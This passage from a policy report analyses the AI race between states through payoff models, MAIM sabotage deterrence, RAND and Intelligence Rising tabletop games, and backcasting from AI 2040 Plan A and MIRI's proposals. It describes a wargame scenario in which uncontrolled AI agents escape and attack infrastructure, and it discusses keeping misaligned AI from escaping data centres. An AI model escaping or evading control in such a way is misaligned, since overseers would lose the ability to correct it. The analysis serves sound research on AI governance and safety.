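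In one example, Δ and σ are both 0.1, *W* is 1 and *C* is 3. The leader wins 73 percent of the time if both states make the same choice, 92 percent if only the leader races and 38 percent if only the laggard races. A state that races and wins has an expected payoff of 0.85 − 0.15 × 3, or 0.40. A state that loses to a racer has an expected payoff of −0.45. The table lists the leader's payoff first.

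| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.10, 0.25 |
| Leader races | 0.37, −0.34 | 0.17, −0.22 |

Mutual pausing is an equilibrium, because the laggard would get 0.25 instead of 0.27 by racing, and the leader would lose far more. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, because each state would do worse by pausing alone. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust". Both states prefer the mutual pause, but each needs to believe the other will keep to it.

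The cost thresholds show how bad a catastrophe must be before a state will pause. Let *R* be the chance that its rival wins when both make the same choice, and let *B* be (1 − *s*)/σ, which is 1.5 here.

- If the rival pauses, the state pauses when *C* is at least *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × *R* − 1.
- If the rival races, it pauses when *C* is at least *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (exp(*B*) − 1) × *R* − 1.

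| Smallest *C* at which | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The leader pauses if the laggard pauses | 0.39 | Any |
| The laggard pauses if the leader pauses | 2.79 | 3.56 |
| The leader pauses if the laggard races | 4.31 | 1.35 |
| The laggard pauses if the leader races | 13.4 | 16.4 |

With a lead of 0.1, mutual pausing becomes stable when *C* reaches 2.79, and it is the only stable outcome when *C* is above 4.31. A lead of 0.2 makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. With that larger lead and a *C* of 3, the leader pauses while the laggard races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

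The paper describes the temptation to race as strongest when the states are level, but its formulas give a more mixed result. Level states may find a pause easy to keep, since they can sustain a mutual one once *C* reaches 1.59, well below the 2.79 needed with a lead of 0.1. Starting a pause may be very hard, however, because if they are already racing, neither will stop alone until *C* reaches 8.86.

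### How much the pause depends on its definition

The threshold of 2.79 also depends on other assumptions. It falls to 1.65 if the winner's advantage is 0.7, and to 1.19 if σ is 0.2. It rises to 4.75 if racing carries a 5 percent risk instead of 15 percent. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one state always wins in their formula, so σ measures how much luck affects who wins.

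This also means that a mutual "pause" ends with one state building a safe superintelligence. Suppose a moratorium instead meant that nobody built one, and each state valued that outcome at half a victory. A state that cheated would then be certain to win the race, with an expected payoff of 0.85 − 0.15 × *C*, so both states would comply if *C* was at least 2.33. If they valued the moratorium at a fifth of a victory, *C* would have to be at least 4.33. A government's willingness to sign therefore depends partly on how satisfied it is with the status quo.

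Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see a loss of control as very damaging. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments began to set up in 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't measure *C*, which represents how a government weighs a catastrophe against victory over a rival. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

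In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing isn't in a state's interest, using a simpler payoff table. They start with a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They then cut the value of racing alone to 3, because a lead in AI may not bring military dominance, and the value of mutual racing to 1, because of the risk of catastrophe.

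They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but under their payoffs it is never worse than holding back and sometimes better. If its rival holds back, a state gets 3 either way. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Their case is stronger once they add the benefits of cooperation, because each state then gets more from mutual restraint than from racing alone, as in the trust game above.

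### Threatening to sabotage the winner

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) add sabotage to the options of racing and pausing. They expect a state to sabotage any rival that seems close to gaining superintelligence for itself, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it. If every state expects to be sabotaged, none has much reason to make the attempt. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

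The argument that the threat of attack can deter a state from bidding for superintelligence can be modelled as a game with three moves. The first state decides whether to make a bid. Its rival sees some signs of what the first state is doing and decides whether to attack the project. The first state then decides whether to retaliate. For the threat to deter a bid, the rival must be able to tell a dangerous project from ordinary AI services and have ways to stop it, from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. The first state must also believe both that its rival will attack if it makes a bid and that holding back will prevent an attack.

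An example with invented numbers shows how hard it is to decide when to sabotage a rival. Suppose that a rival's successful bid to win the AI race would do 100 units of harm to the watching state, sabotage stops a real bid 80 percent of the time, and retaliation for each attack does 20 units of harm to the attacker. Attacking is worthwhile if there is more than a 25 percent chance that the bid is real. Now suppose that the rival makes a bid in one year out of 20, and that spies notice 90 percent of real bids but also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of years without one. After an alarm, there is a 32 percent chance that the bid is real, so the watching state should attack, even though about two-thirds of its attacks would hit harmless projects.

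The bidder might not be deterred either. Its bid would succeed 28 percent of the time. If it gains 100 from success and loses 20 from an attack, bidding is worth 10 on average. Holding back is worth −2, because a false alarm can still lead to an attack. The bidder would hold back only if it lost more than 35 from an attack.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes and answers a related objection from RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues, that a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so the threat may not change its mind. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a rival goes ahead. The rival would have to spend money on protection, which slows its research, and it might choose less dangerous methods if other states threatened only the most dangerous ones. This is a good reason to think threats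 would slow a rival's bid, but it gives up part of the original claim that they would prevent one.

### Can states see a bid coming?

Counting chips and data centres may not reveal how close a country is to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised American officials in January 2025 partly because better algorithms had reduced the computing power it needed. A rival might also attack a state that was stockpiling chips only for an ordinary cloud service. Spies would have to watch many laboratories, and the access they need to monitor a rival would also let them steal its methods.

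Hendrycks and Khoja want states to treat an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy, as clear grounds for disruption. Outsiders would find this difficult to detect. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR needed 11 weeks to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. David Abecassis, a critic of the proposal, warns that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months or years under most projections, and that inspections could support earlier red lines if this one came too late.

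They also argue that threats don't need exact limits. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack must be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the threat by shutting down the American power grid. But a vague threat works best when the state making it can tell that something has happened, and a national blackout is much easier to recognise than a change in who is doing the research at an AI company.

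The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* points out that deterrence by sabotage assumes states can monitor AI progress and interrupt it early enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI. It also describes an earlier proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which countries would first agree to a moratorium and then be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. An agreement with inspectors would give states a clearer basis for enforcement than their private guesses about a rival's progress.

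### Escalation and hardened facilities

Protecting data centres against sabotage could make missile strikes more likely. In the earlier example, sabotage stopped a bid 80 percent of the time and lowered the attacker's payoff by 20. Suppose a missile strike works 90 percent of the time but lowers the payoff by 60. A state that is 90 percent sure its rival is making a bid gains 52 on average from sabotage and 21 from missiles, so it chooses sabotage. If better security cuts the success rate of sabotage to 30 percent, the state gains only 7 from sabotage and does better by firing missiles.

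Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that a government might strike a data centre in the mistaken belief that a rival is training its best model there. This worries them especially if companies use AI to find and fix their own security flaws. They also expect better algorithms and distributed training to eventually make giant data centres unnecessary, which would leave attackers without an obvious target.

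Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, and that hardening them would take time and money that a competitor can't spare. They consider MAIM a temporary arrangement, meant to last until states can verify a better one. They also say a rival that hardens its facilities and refuses to negotiate would reveal its intentions. That seems too confident, because a company that improves its security only to keep thieves out, as OpenBrain does in AI 2027 after China steals its model, could look much the same from abroad.

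Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the race for superintelligence creates the danger of escalation, and that states would consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They say agreed steps and regular communication would make mistakes less likely. This is persuasive if governments already see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to their survival. Wildeford is more sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja report that he and Oscar Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, since the two are probably only months apart. If governments share this doubt, announcing a policy of sabotage could create a new danger.

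The threat of sabotage can also sustain a pause that would otherwise fail. In the moratorium model with a lead of 0.2 and a *C* of 3, the laggard expects 0.15 from racing and 0.12 from pausing, so it races. If the leader had more than about a 21 percent chance of stopping the laggard and leaving it with nothing, the laggard would do better to pause. A similar threat might discourage an outsider from using a six-month delay to catch up, as long as the outsider's government didn't respond with an attack of its own.

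### Three models of the same rivalry

| | Tan's preemption model | Roussel and colleagues' moratorium model | Hendrycks and colleagues' sabotage argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Deploy or wait | Race or pause | Bid or hold back; attack or tolerate a bid; retaliate or not |
| Information | Each state knows the payoffs and expects its rival to deploy | Each state knows the lead, the odds and the cost of catastrophe | Each state sees imperfect signs of its rival's progress |
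| Who bears the disaster | Both states | Both states | Everyone if control is lost; the rivals of the winner if it keeps control |
| Result | A worse disaster doesn't deter deployment | Mutual pausing is stable if a catastrophe would cost enough | The threat of sabotage discourages bids |
| Assumption whose reversal would overturn the result | The rival will deploy if this state waits | Pausing makes the winner's AI safer | States can detect a bid and stop it in time |

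A model of rival states shows that they would have reason to behave as it describes if its assumptions held. It doesn't show that real states are in that situation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, although Donald Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. They add that AI capability is harder to count than planes or missiles, so the US and Chinese governments could each believe they were ahead.

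Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if one country races because it expects the other to, it may give the other a reason to race. The chance that China deploys would then depend partly on what the United States does, whereas Tan's model fixes it at 100 percent.

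## Playing out decisions in tabletop games

In the scenario AI 2027, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using a dangerous AI system, but the same few authors decided how all ten members voted. In a tabletop game, different people play the decision-makers and respond as the scenario unfolds. They choose at the same time, each knows only part of the situation, and their aims conflict.

Suppose a scenario about the mutual six-month delay has the second-placed developer cheat in the third month. The writer already knows whether the auditors will notice, but a player in the developer's position doesn't, and she can't be sure that the leader isn't cheating too. If she cheats, we learn that a real person was tempted to in that situation, which we can't learn from a writer's decision. How much we can infer about real companies from her choice depends on who she is and what the organisers told her.

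### A crisis in two hours

The American research organisation RAND runs a series of games called Infinite Potential, in which players advise on a single crisis. The series uses RAND's "Day After" method, which dates from earlier studies of nuclear proliferation. A game typically lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one game from start to finish.

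The designers choose what they want to learn, write the crisis and invite the players. For Robot Insurgency, they wanted to know what the American government would need if AI agents escaped human control and attacked computer systems. They set the story 12 to 18 months ahead in an otherwise familiar world, much like a nearcast. A session then goes as follows:

1. **Briefing.** The players become members of the committee of senior officials that advises the President on national security. An expert tells them that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles.
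2. **First turn.** Nobody knows who is responsible. A facilitator, playing the National Security Advisor, leads a discussion of what to recommend.
3. **Second turn.** A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories. The players advise the President again.
4. **Debriefing.** The players look back at their first recommendations. In some sessions they also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

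Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND's analysts later look for the judgements that most influenced it and the capabilities and plans that players wanted.

In many games, an adjudicator decides the results of the players' moves. Robot Insurgency hardly needs one, because the designers write the second turn in advance and the agents spread no matter what the players advise. This makes sessions easier to compare, but the players never find out whether their advice would have worked.

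The players' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both, so the players looked for steps that would make sense either way, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

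### Companies and states over several turns

In Intelligence Rising, players face the consequences of their decisions. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what three facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams, usually of two or three people, play two governments and two technology companies developing increasingly powerful AI.

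Each turn covers about two years. A team chooses two policy actions, which it describes in its own words, and divides its research effort among the technologies on a chart that shows which advances depend on which. Teams commit to their choices before seeing each other's, and they can keep their moves secret. The facilitator then decides all the outcomes at once, using dice and each team's scores for military, cyber and diplomatic power.

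If the teams agree to slow down, the facilitator may ask each one privately whether it will comply. Defecting is harder if the teams have put a lot of effort into verification. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. When teams did sign a treaty, at least one team with substantial research capacity usually defected. Teams very often stole AI models or research secrets. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it deploying the most advanced AI.

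In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy this AI the option to wait. No team delayed because of safety concerns, although many players knew the field well. Some teams paused at an earlier stage, and those games often ended better.

The game may encourage teams to refuse to wait. Several teams often reach the most advanced AI on the final turn, when a team that waits has little time left to benefit, whereas a real company would still be around to benefit later. The rules may also partly explain why better results followed early pauses, because the facilitator decides how safe an advanced system is.

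The designers also set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. It is therefore not very surprising that governments usually fell behind. The result still depended partly on the players, who could have acted early but usually did not.

The facilitators found that players portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States. But the players came mostly from Europe and North America. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China, and eight were fully remote. The finding is therefore better evidence of how Western players imagine the Chinese government than of how it would behave.

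Reliance on memory is another weakness, because facilitators filled in a report form after only 17 of the games. Each facilitator listed recurring patterns separately, and a colleague who hadn't run the games helped them group the lists. This was a sensible precaution, but the three facilitators had also designed the game, adjudicated it and helped write the paper.

Someone studying the mutual delay could use both designs. A Day After game would suit the morning after an auditor reports a secret training run, when officials have two hours to recommend a response. A game like Intelligence Rising would be better for the months before, when companies decide whether to start such a run.

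### What RAND's players did and what they asked for

According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, RAND researchers have run hundreds of these simulations. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes one scenario, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) took the method to three European governments, as described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. The table shows who played in these and some other series.

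| Scenario | When | Games | Players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Two months from spring 2025 | 4 | Current and former American officials, analysts |
| Cyber Surprise | 2025 | 6 | RAND analysts, outside experts, some former senior security officials |
| Viral Uplift | Published April 2026 | 10 | 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts |
| Societal Warfare | June 2025 to April 2026 | 7 | Former federal officials, law students, academics, RAND researchers |
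| Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society | April 2025 to May 2026 | 26 | Former officials, business and civil-society leaders, AI policy experts, think-tank researchers |
| AI safety and cyber misuse | Published July 2026 | 3 | Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France |

Two other reports combine several scenarios. One covers 26 games that RAND ran between June 2025 and February 2026, using five scenarios: Cyber Surprise, Business and Civil Society, Remote Control, and two about energy, one in Europe and one on the Korean Peninsula. The other covers 17 games that RAND ran in Europe or with European scenarios between October 2025 and February 2026. All the game counts add up to 99, but the number of separate games may well be lower because some scenarios appear in more than one report.

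*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter's account of RAND's findings, reports that players in the Cyber Surprise scenario were very willing to escalate. In the scenario, China has an AI system that repairs software so quickly that American spies are losing their access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American industries and Taiwan. Many players wanted to sabotage the system or use the remaining access before it was gone, and some raised the possibility of stealing the model.

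The players were also largely guessing, because they didn't know what the Chinese system could do, how far comparable American models had progressed or whether China had launched the attacks. This complicates the argument that the threat of sabotage would keep rivals in check, since the players turned to sabotage without the knowledge needed to aim a threat well. However, the designers had given them limited time to act. RAND could run a version in which American access is secure to see how much of the aggression comes from the deadline.

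Players had similar trouble identifying the attacker in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*. In the scenario, China exploits American anger about AI and job losses, and the campaign escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players found it so hard to tell protest from foreign interference that they struggled to decide on a response in time.

The economic games produced more warnings than decisions. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* reports that in nearly all of them, players feared AI could displace workers faster than retraining and unemployment systems could respond. They also saw no easy way to slow adoption without losing ground to China. Agreement across so many groups shows that the worry is common, but it doesn't measure how many jobs AI will replace. The players had also just been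 through a scenario about severe disruption, which may have heightened their concern.

After Robot Insurgency, players wanted response plans, backup communications and faster ways to analyse AI systems. In the economic report, RAND's researchers recommend emergency spending powers that take effect when job losses pass a threshold, and trials of a universal basic income. These may be good ideas, but wanting a plan in a crisis doesn't show that it would have helped. RAND could test a plan by giving it to half the groups and comparing their decisions with those of the other half.

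The way researchers summarise games also affects what readers learn. RAND used an internal AI tool to combine 26 sets of notes from the economic games, then reviewed the result for accuracy. This makes the notes manageable, but a search for common themes could easily miss an unusual idea from a single group.

### From the table to the scenario

The AI Futures Project uses a tabletop exercise to help write its scenarios. People play governments, AI companies and other actors as AI becomes more powerful, and a game master decides what their moves achieve. About 25 such exercises informed AI 2027.

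Games help a scenario writer most where trends give little guidance, for example on whether a company would tell the President that its model had misbehaved. But if 15 of 25 groups shut the model down and ten keep using it, the writer has to pick one outcome or write two branches. Either way, readers won't know how the groups split unless the writer publishes the count.

Scenarios also influence later games. The exercise is now often called the AI 2027 exercise, and another version resembles the project's later scenario, AI 2040: Plan A. In that version, the American government leads an international agreement to pause, and is much more worried and competent than one participant expected. If players act as a scenario describes, this is weak evidence that the scenario is realistic, because many of them may have read it.

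Longer games aren't necessarily more informative. One player thought they had learned about as much from an hour and a half of a similar game as from more than six hours of the AI Futures exercise. In both, they wished the results of creative strategies depended less on a busy game master's quick decisions.

### Language models as players and adjudicators

Language models could make games much cheaper to repeat by playing some of the roles or adjudicating. In the 2026 race experiment, the models mostly played more extremely and with less variety than people, but that game had no alliances to negotiate or attackers to identify.

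*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compares how people and models predict the payoffs of games. Models without step-by-step reasoning made predictions more like one another's than like people's. Reasoning models came closer to people's predictions but still differed on particular games. If models are also this alike in a simulated crisis, a group of them may agree too quickly for the organisers to hear the arguments they wanted.

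Some research also covers crises. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which applies the practices of wargame adjudicators to AI judges, cites two studies from 2024, one on the risk that models will escalate military and diplomatic conflicts and the other on how models differ from human experts in wargames. The models of 2024 are now several generations old, so anyone who wants a current model to play an official should first run the same crisis with both that model and human experts.

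A fast automated adjudicator might help an overworked game master. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) describes a model trained partly on records of 2,847 wargames. Its developers claim that it makes more than 200 rulings an hour, against 15 to 20 for a person, and is 89 percent reliable when compared with human adjudicators.

Even if that means agreement on 89 percent of rulings, all the rulings in a 20-ruling game would match a person's only about 10 percent of the time, assuming each match is independent. A single different ruling, such as whether a theft succeeds, could change the rest of the game. Two human adjudicators might not agree any more often, though, so the developers' figure needs to be compared with how often two people agree.

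### Can games show how often something would happen?

If the choice to wait had come up in all 43 games of Intelligence Rising and no team had taken it, we could be 95 percent confident that the true rate of waiting was below about 7 percent. But that limit would apply only to similar players under the same rules and facilitators, so it wouldn't be an estimate of how often companies would wait.

The players aren't a random sample of decision-makers. Of the 50 players in the four Robot Insurgency games, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts. All 11 players in the last game were officials, compared with one of the 12 in the game before it. Any difference in how these two groups behaved might have come from their backgrounds, but it might also have come from chance or the small changes the designers made between games.

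Researchers traditionally revise Day After games between sessions. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a 1995 game about a conflict with Iran that researchers ran six times, revising it as they went. Revisions can sharpen the discussion, but they make it harder to tell why two groups reached different conclusions.

A controlled comparison would change only one feature of the game. To test whether inspections would protect a mutual delay, researchers could randomly assign groups to a game with an auditor or to an identical game without one. They would decide beforehand what counts as cheating, and adjudicators would follow fixed rules. They would count each game, rather than each player, as one observation, because one player's cheating can lead the others to cheat.

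Measuring an auditor's effect on compliance would take many games. Suppose all signatories comply in 30 percent of the games without an auditor and 60 percent of the games with one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 40 games of each version, or 80 in total. With 12 players in each game, that means 960 people, and senior officials would be hard to recruit in such numbers. Researchers could start with students and use officials to check the most important results, although the two groups might react differently.

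Defenders of games can reply that games are meant to find options people have overlooked, and that frequencies don't matter much for this. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), wargame researcher Yuna Wong cites an observation by Thomas Schelling, a Nobel laureate who also designed games, that even very intelligent people can't list the things that haven't occurred to them. An opponent's unexpected move can reveal one of those things, and a single game may be enough.

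The facilitators of Intelligence Rising came to think an AI agreement must guarantee both sides' independence, because a state that fears domination may attack before its rival can deploy its AI. Without that lesson, someone drafting a six-month mutual delay might focus on the delay and forget to settle what each side may do afterwards. Games can also suggest options that nobody tried. After one AI game, for example, a player thought China should have pushed much harder for an early deal.

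This is a much better argument for games than any count of how often players raced. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that government teams often struggled to think of inventive policies, so a game doesn't reliably produce new ideas. Organisers could ask players to list their options beforehand and count the useful ones that appear only during play. They would also need a comparison group that discusses the crisis for the same two hours without playing roles, since people might think of as many new options through discussion alone.

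## Working backwards from futures judged safe and beneficial

Few of the teams that played Intelligence Rising agreed to slow down, so researchers can learn more from their games about how agreements fail than about what a successful one would need. Backcasting starts with a description of a good outcome at some date. The researcher lists the conditions it requires, asks what would have to be true before each of them, and continues until she reaches a step that someone can take now.

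John Robinson, a Canadian energy researcher, named the method "backcasting" in the early 1980s. Energy forecasts mostly extended past demand, and he wanted to ask how a society could reach a future it preferred. Suppose a country wants to heat every home without fossil fuels by 2050. If a boiler lasts 20 years, builders must fit the last gas boiler by 2030. Enough people must be able to install heat pumps by then, so colleges have to start training them in about 2027. Someone forecasting from today's boiler sales would probably not consider this training.

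### The deal in AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed attempt to work backwards from a safe and beneficial future with AI is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), by Kokotajlo and five colleagues. They offer it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

The outcome that the scenario presents as good involves more than survival. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo gives four principles: buy time, make AI research public, spread AI widely and keep the progress reversible. The scenario runs forwards, year by year, but its logic is easier to follow by starting from the end.

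| Date in the story | What happens | What has to hold first |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | People give AI systems the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows | People are very confident that these systems are aligned |
| Mid-2030s to 2040 | Both countries stop at AI about as good as the best human experts and use it to study alignment | The AI systems can't escape their data centres, even if they are misaligned |
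| From 2030 | Training resumes under a shared limit on capability, which rises over time | Companies publish their methods, states can inspect one another's data centres, and thieves can't steal the models |
| 2029 | Large-scale AI research stops for about six months | Both countries declare their chips and can check how the other uses them |
| 2028 or 2029 | An American president proposes the deal and China accepts | Both governments fear the race more than they fear the deal |

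Neither country trusts the other, so most of the plan concerns verification. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that few companies design or make AI chips, and almost all of them are in places that America or China can influence. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory and trace old ones through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The chips would go to licensed data centres where the other country could install monitoring devices. Alexander expects these devices to take one or two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox report an initial hardware cost of a few billion dollars.

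Even on the slower path, only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, and the government supports everyone else with a "citizen's dividend" funded by AI-driven growth.

The AI Futures Project puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at only 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo thinks that even if the plan happened, there would be about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. Together, these estimates give a 4 to 17 percent chance that the world follows such a plan and avoids catastrophe. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* is more optimistic about the outcome, giving a 95 percent chance of a great future if people carry out the plan well for ten years. It also warns that a crude slowdown could use up political support and leave more chips for a later race.

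### More chips and a faster breakdown

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, is about this growing stock of chips. In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The extra chips help with safety research, but if the deal collapsed, they would also speed up an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster.

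In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the AI Futures Project estimates that having a tenth of the computing power would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 percent confidence interval from 3.5 to 8. The table applies these figures to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030, on the assumption that every tenfold change in computing power has the same effect.

| Effect of a tenfold change | Hidden project with 1.5% of the 2030 chips | Deal collapses in 2033 | Deal collapses in 2040 |
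|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 10 years | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 6 times | 26 years | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 times | 44 years | 6 days | 2 hours |

In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander describes the collapse of the deal as the biggest risk of going too slowly. A hidden project is the second biggest, because the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors miss could eventually be used to build superintelligence. The table shows that no single assumption about how much computing power matters makes both risks small. If it matters a lot, a hidden project would be slow, but a breakdown of the deal would unfold extremely fast. If it matters less, governments would have a few weeks to respond to a breakdown, but a hidden project would need only a decade, and perhaps less because it could copy the research that everyone else has to publish.

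Davidson would start by banning new chip factories and data centres while letting algorithms improve slowly. The drawbacks are that better algorithms leak to hidden projects more easily than chips do and may produce AI whose reasoning people can't read. But he argues that governments could easily allow more chips later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy valuable data centres that turned out to be dangerous. This seems a good reason to start with his approach, though he isn't sure whether it is safer overall.

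Plan A proposes "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", in which America builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, so that each can quickly destroy the other's if the deal fails. Davidson doubts that either would do it. If America cheated, China could retaliate only by starting an exchange in which both countries lost their data centres, chip factories and most of their new robot industry. China would also fall further behind. In the scenario, it has 20 percent of the world's computing power by 2040 to America's 35, but if only the older chips each country keeps in storage survived, it would have 8 percent to America's 80.

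### Who settles a disagreement?

Chips can be counted, but the scenario gives much less detail on how the two governments would decide which research to forbid. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators see no problem with this, but American regulators want a ban. The two presidents argue by phone until Xi Jinping gives in.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that agreements normally exist to replace this kind of bargaining. A government asked to put much of its economy within a rival's reach will want to know what steps would come between a complaint and the destruction of its data centres. In a reply to the post, a member of the scenario team said they had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better design, and thought even their loose arrangement would improve on the present. Planned Obsolescence's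 *Total research transparency would be nice* is more sympathetic, and presents open research as a way for people to find out which practices are frightening and stop them. But in the scenario, the two governments disagreed about how dangerous the Chinese research was even though everyone could see it.

The critic also doubts that China would want the deal. The scenario assumes that China is losing the race and knows it, but China already leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation, and its leaders may not think that an eight-month lag in AI will ruin them. The reply was that whichever country is falling behind has more reason to sign, so if China catches up, America may become keener to sign. This argument holds only if each side judges its position correctly. If both governments believe they are ahead, as Rendall and colleagues think possible, neither has much reason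 to propose a deal.

China might also sign an agreement and then cheat. The AI Futures Project gives a hidden Chinese project less than a 10 percent chance of winning and concludes that it wouldn't be worth attempting. A reader replied that slowing America down could be a goal in itself, in which case China would gain even if its project failed.

Under Plan A, the deal then has to last a little over ten years. The START nuclear treaties held for about three decades, but the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, by Alexander's count. The subjects the AI Futures Project would like others to study include how quickly past agreements decayed, Chinese politics, and whether companies can tell early on that their models are safe from theft.

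### MIRI's four courses

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) considers the present course unacceptably likely to end in human extinction. In 2025 it compared four courses that governments might take and used them to draw up a list of research questions. Broadly, a course has to be stable, so that it doesn't turn into a different one before it has served its purpose, and viable, so that it leads to an acceptable outcome if it lasts. The table gives examples of the resulting questions.

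| Course | Is it stable? | Is it viable? |
|---|---|---|
| Countries build an "off switch", the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and then halt | Will states keep complying as chips and algorithms improve? | Can inspectors find enough of the chips, and what would allow work to restart? |
| The United States runs a national project to get there first | Will rivals steal its models or attack it? | Can it align its AI in a hurry, and who will control the result? |
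| Governments regulate AI companies lightly | Will they stay out once AI matters to national security? | Can anyone keep dangerous models from spreading? |
| States threaten to sabotage one another's projects | Can they still find and reach those projects in five years? | Will the threats buy time for something better, or start a war? |

MIRI favours the halt because a national project and light regulation both allow someone to keep building more powerful AI before anyone knows how to control it. Threats of sabotage prevent this only while they work. An off switch would also be useful to a government that doesn't yet want a halt, because the government could use it after a serious warning.

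MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), acknowledges that under a halt the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. It recommends the halt anyway, on the grounds that a race would be more dangerous.

*AI 2040 Plan A* includes an indefinite halt, called "Plan S", in its scenario, and a co-author wrote in the discussion of the piece that Plan S might even be better than Plan A. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* favors a halt if the agreement would be stable and more capable AI wouldn't help much with safety research, and Plan A if the agreement would probably collapse and more capable AI would be both safe and helpful. It predicts that even a well-run halt would fail within a decade or so.

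Both plans begin with the same steps, though. Each country has to declare its chips, let others verify the declaration and stop large training runs. People who disagree about what should happen in 2035 could therefore work together for several years.

### What counts as a good outcome

Some of the disagreement is about which future to aim for. Some people define success as avoiding catastrophe, so for them it is enough that humans survive and keep control. Others have a particular society in mind, perhaps one in which AI has cured most diseases and everyone shares the wealth. The philosopher William MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", an intermediate state from which very good futures can still be reached, without deciding in advance which is best.

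A path can succeed by one of these standards and fail by another.

| Path | Humans survive and keep control | Everyone shares great wealth by 2040 | Good futures stay reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 50-year halt on more capable AI | Success, if it holds | Probably failure | Success, if people can lift it |
| One government builds obedient superintelligence and imposes its own values for good | Success, since some humans keep control | Possibly success | Failure |
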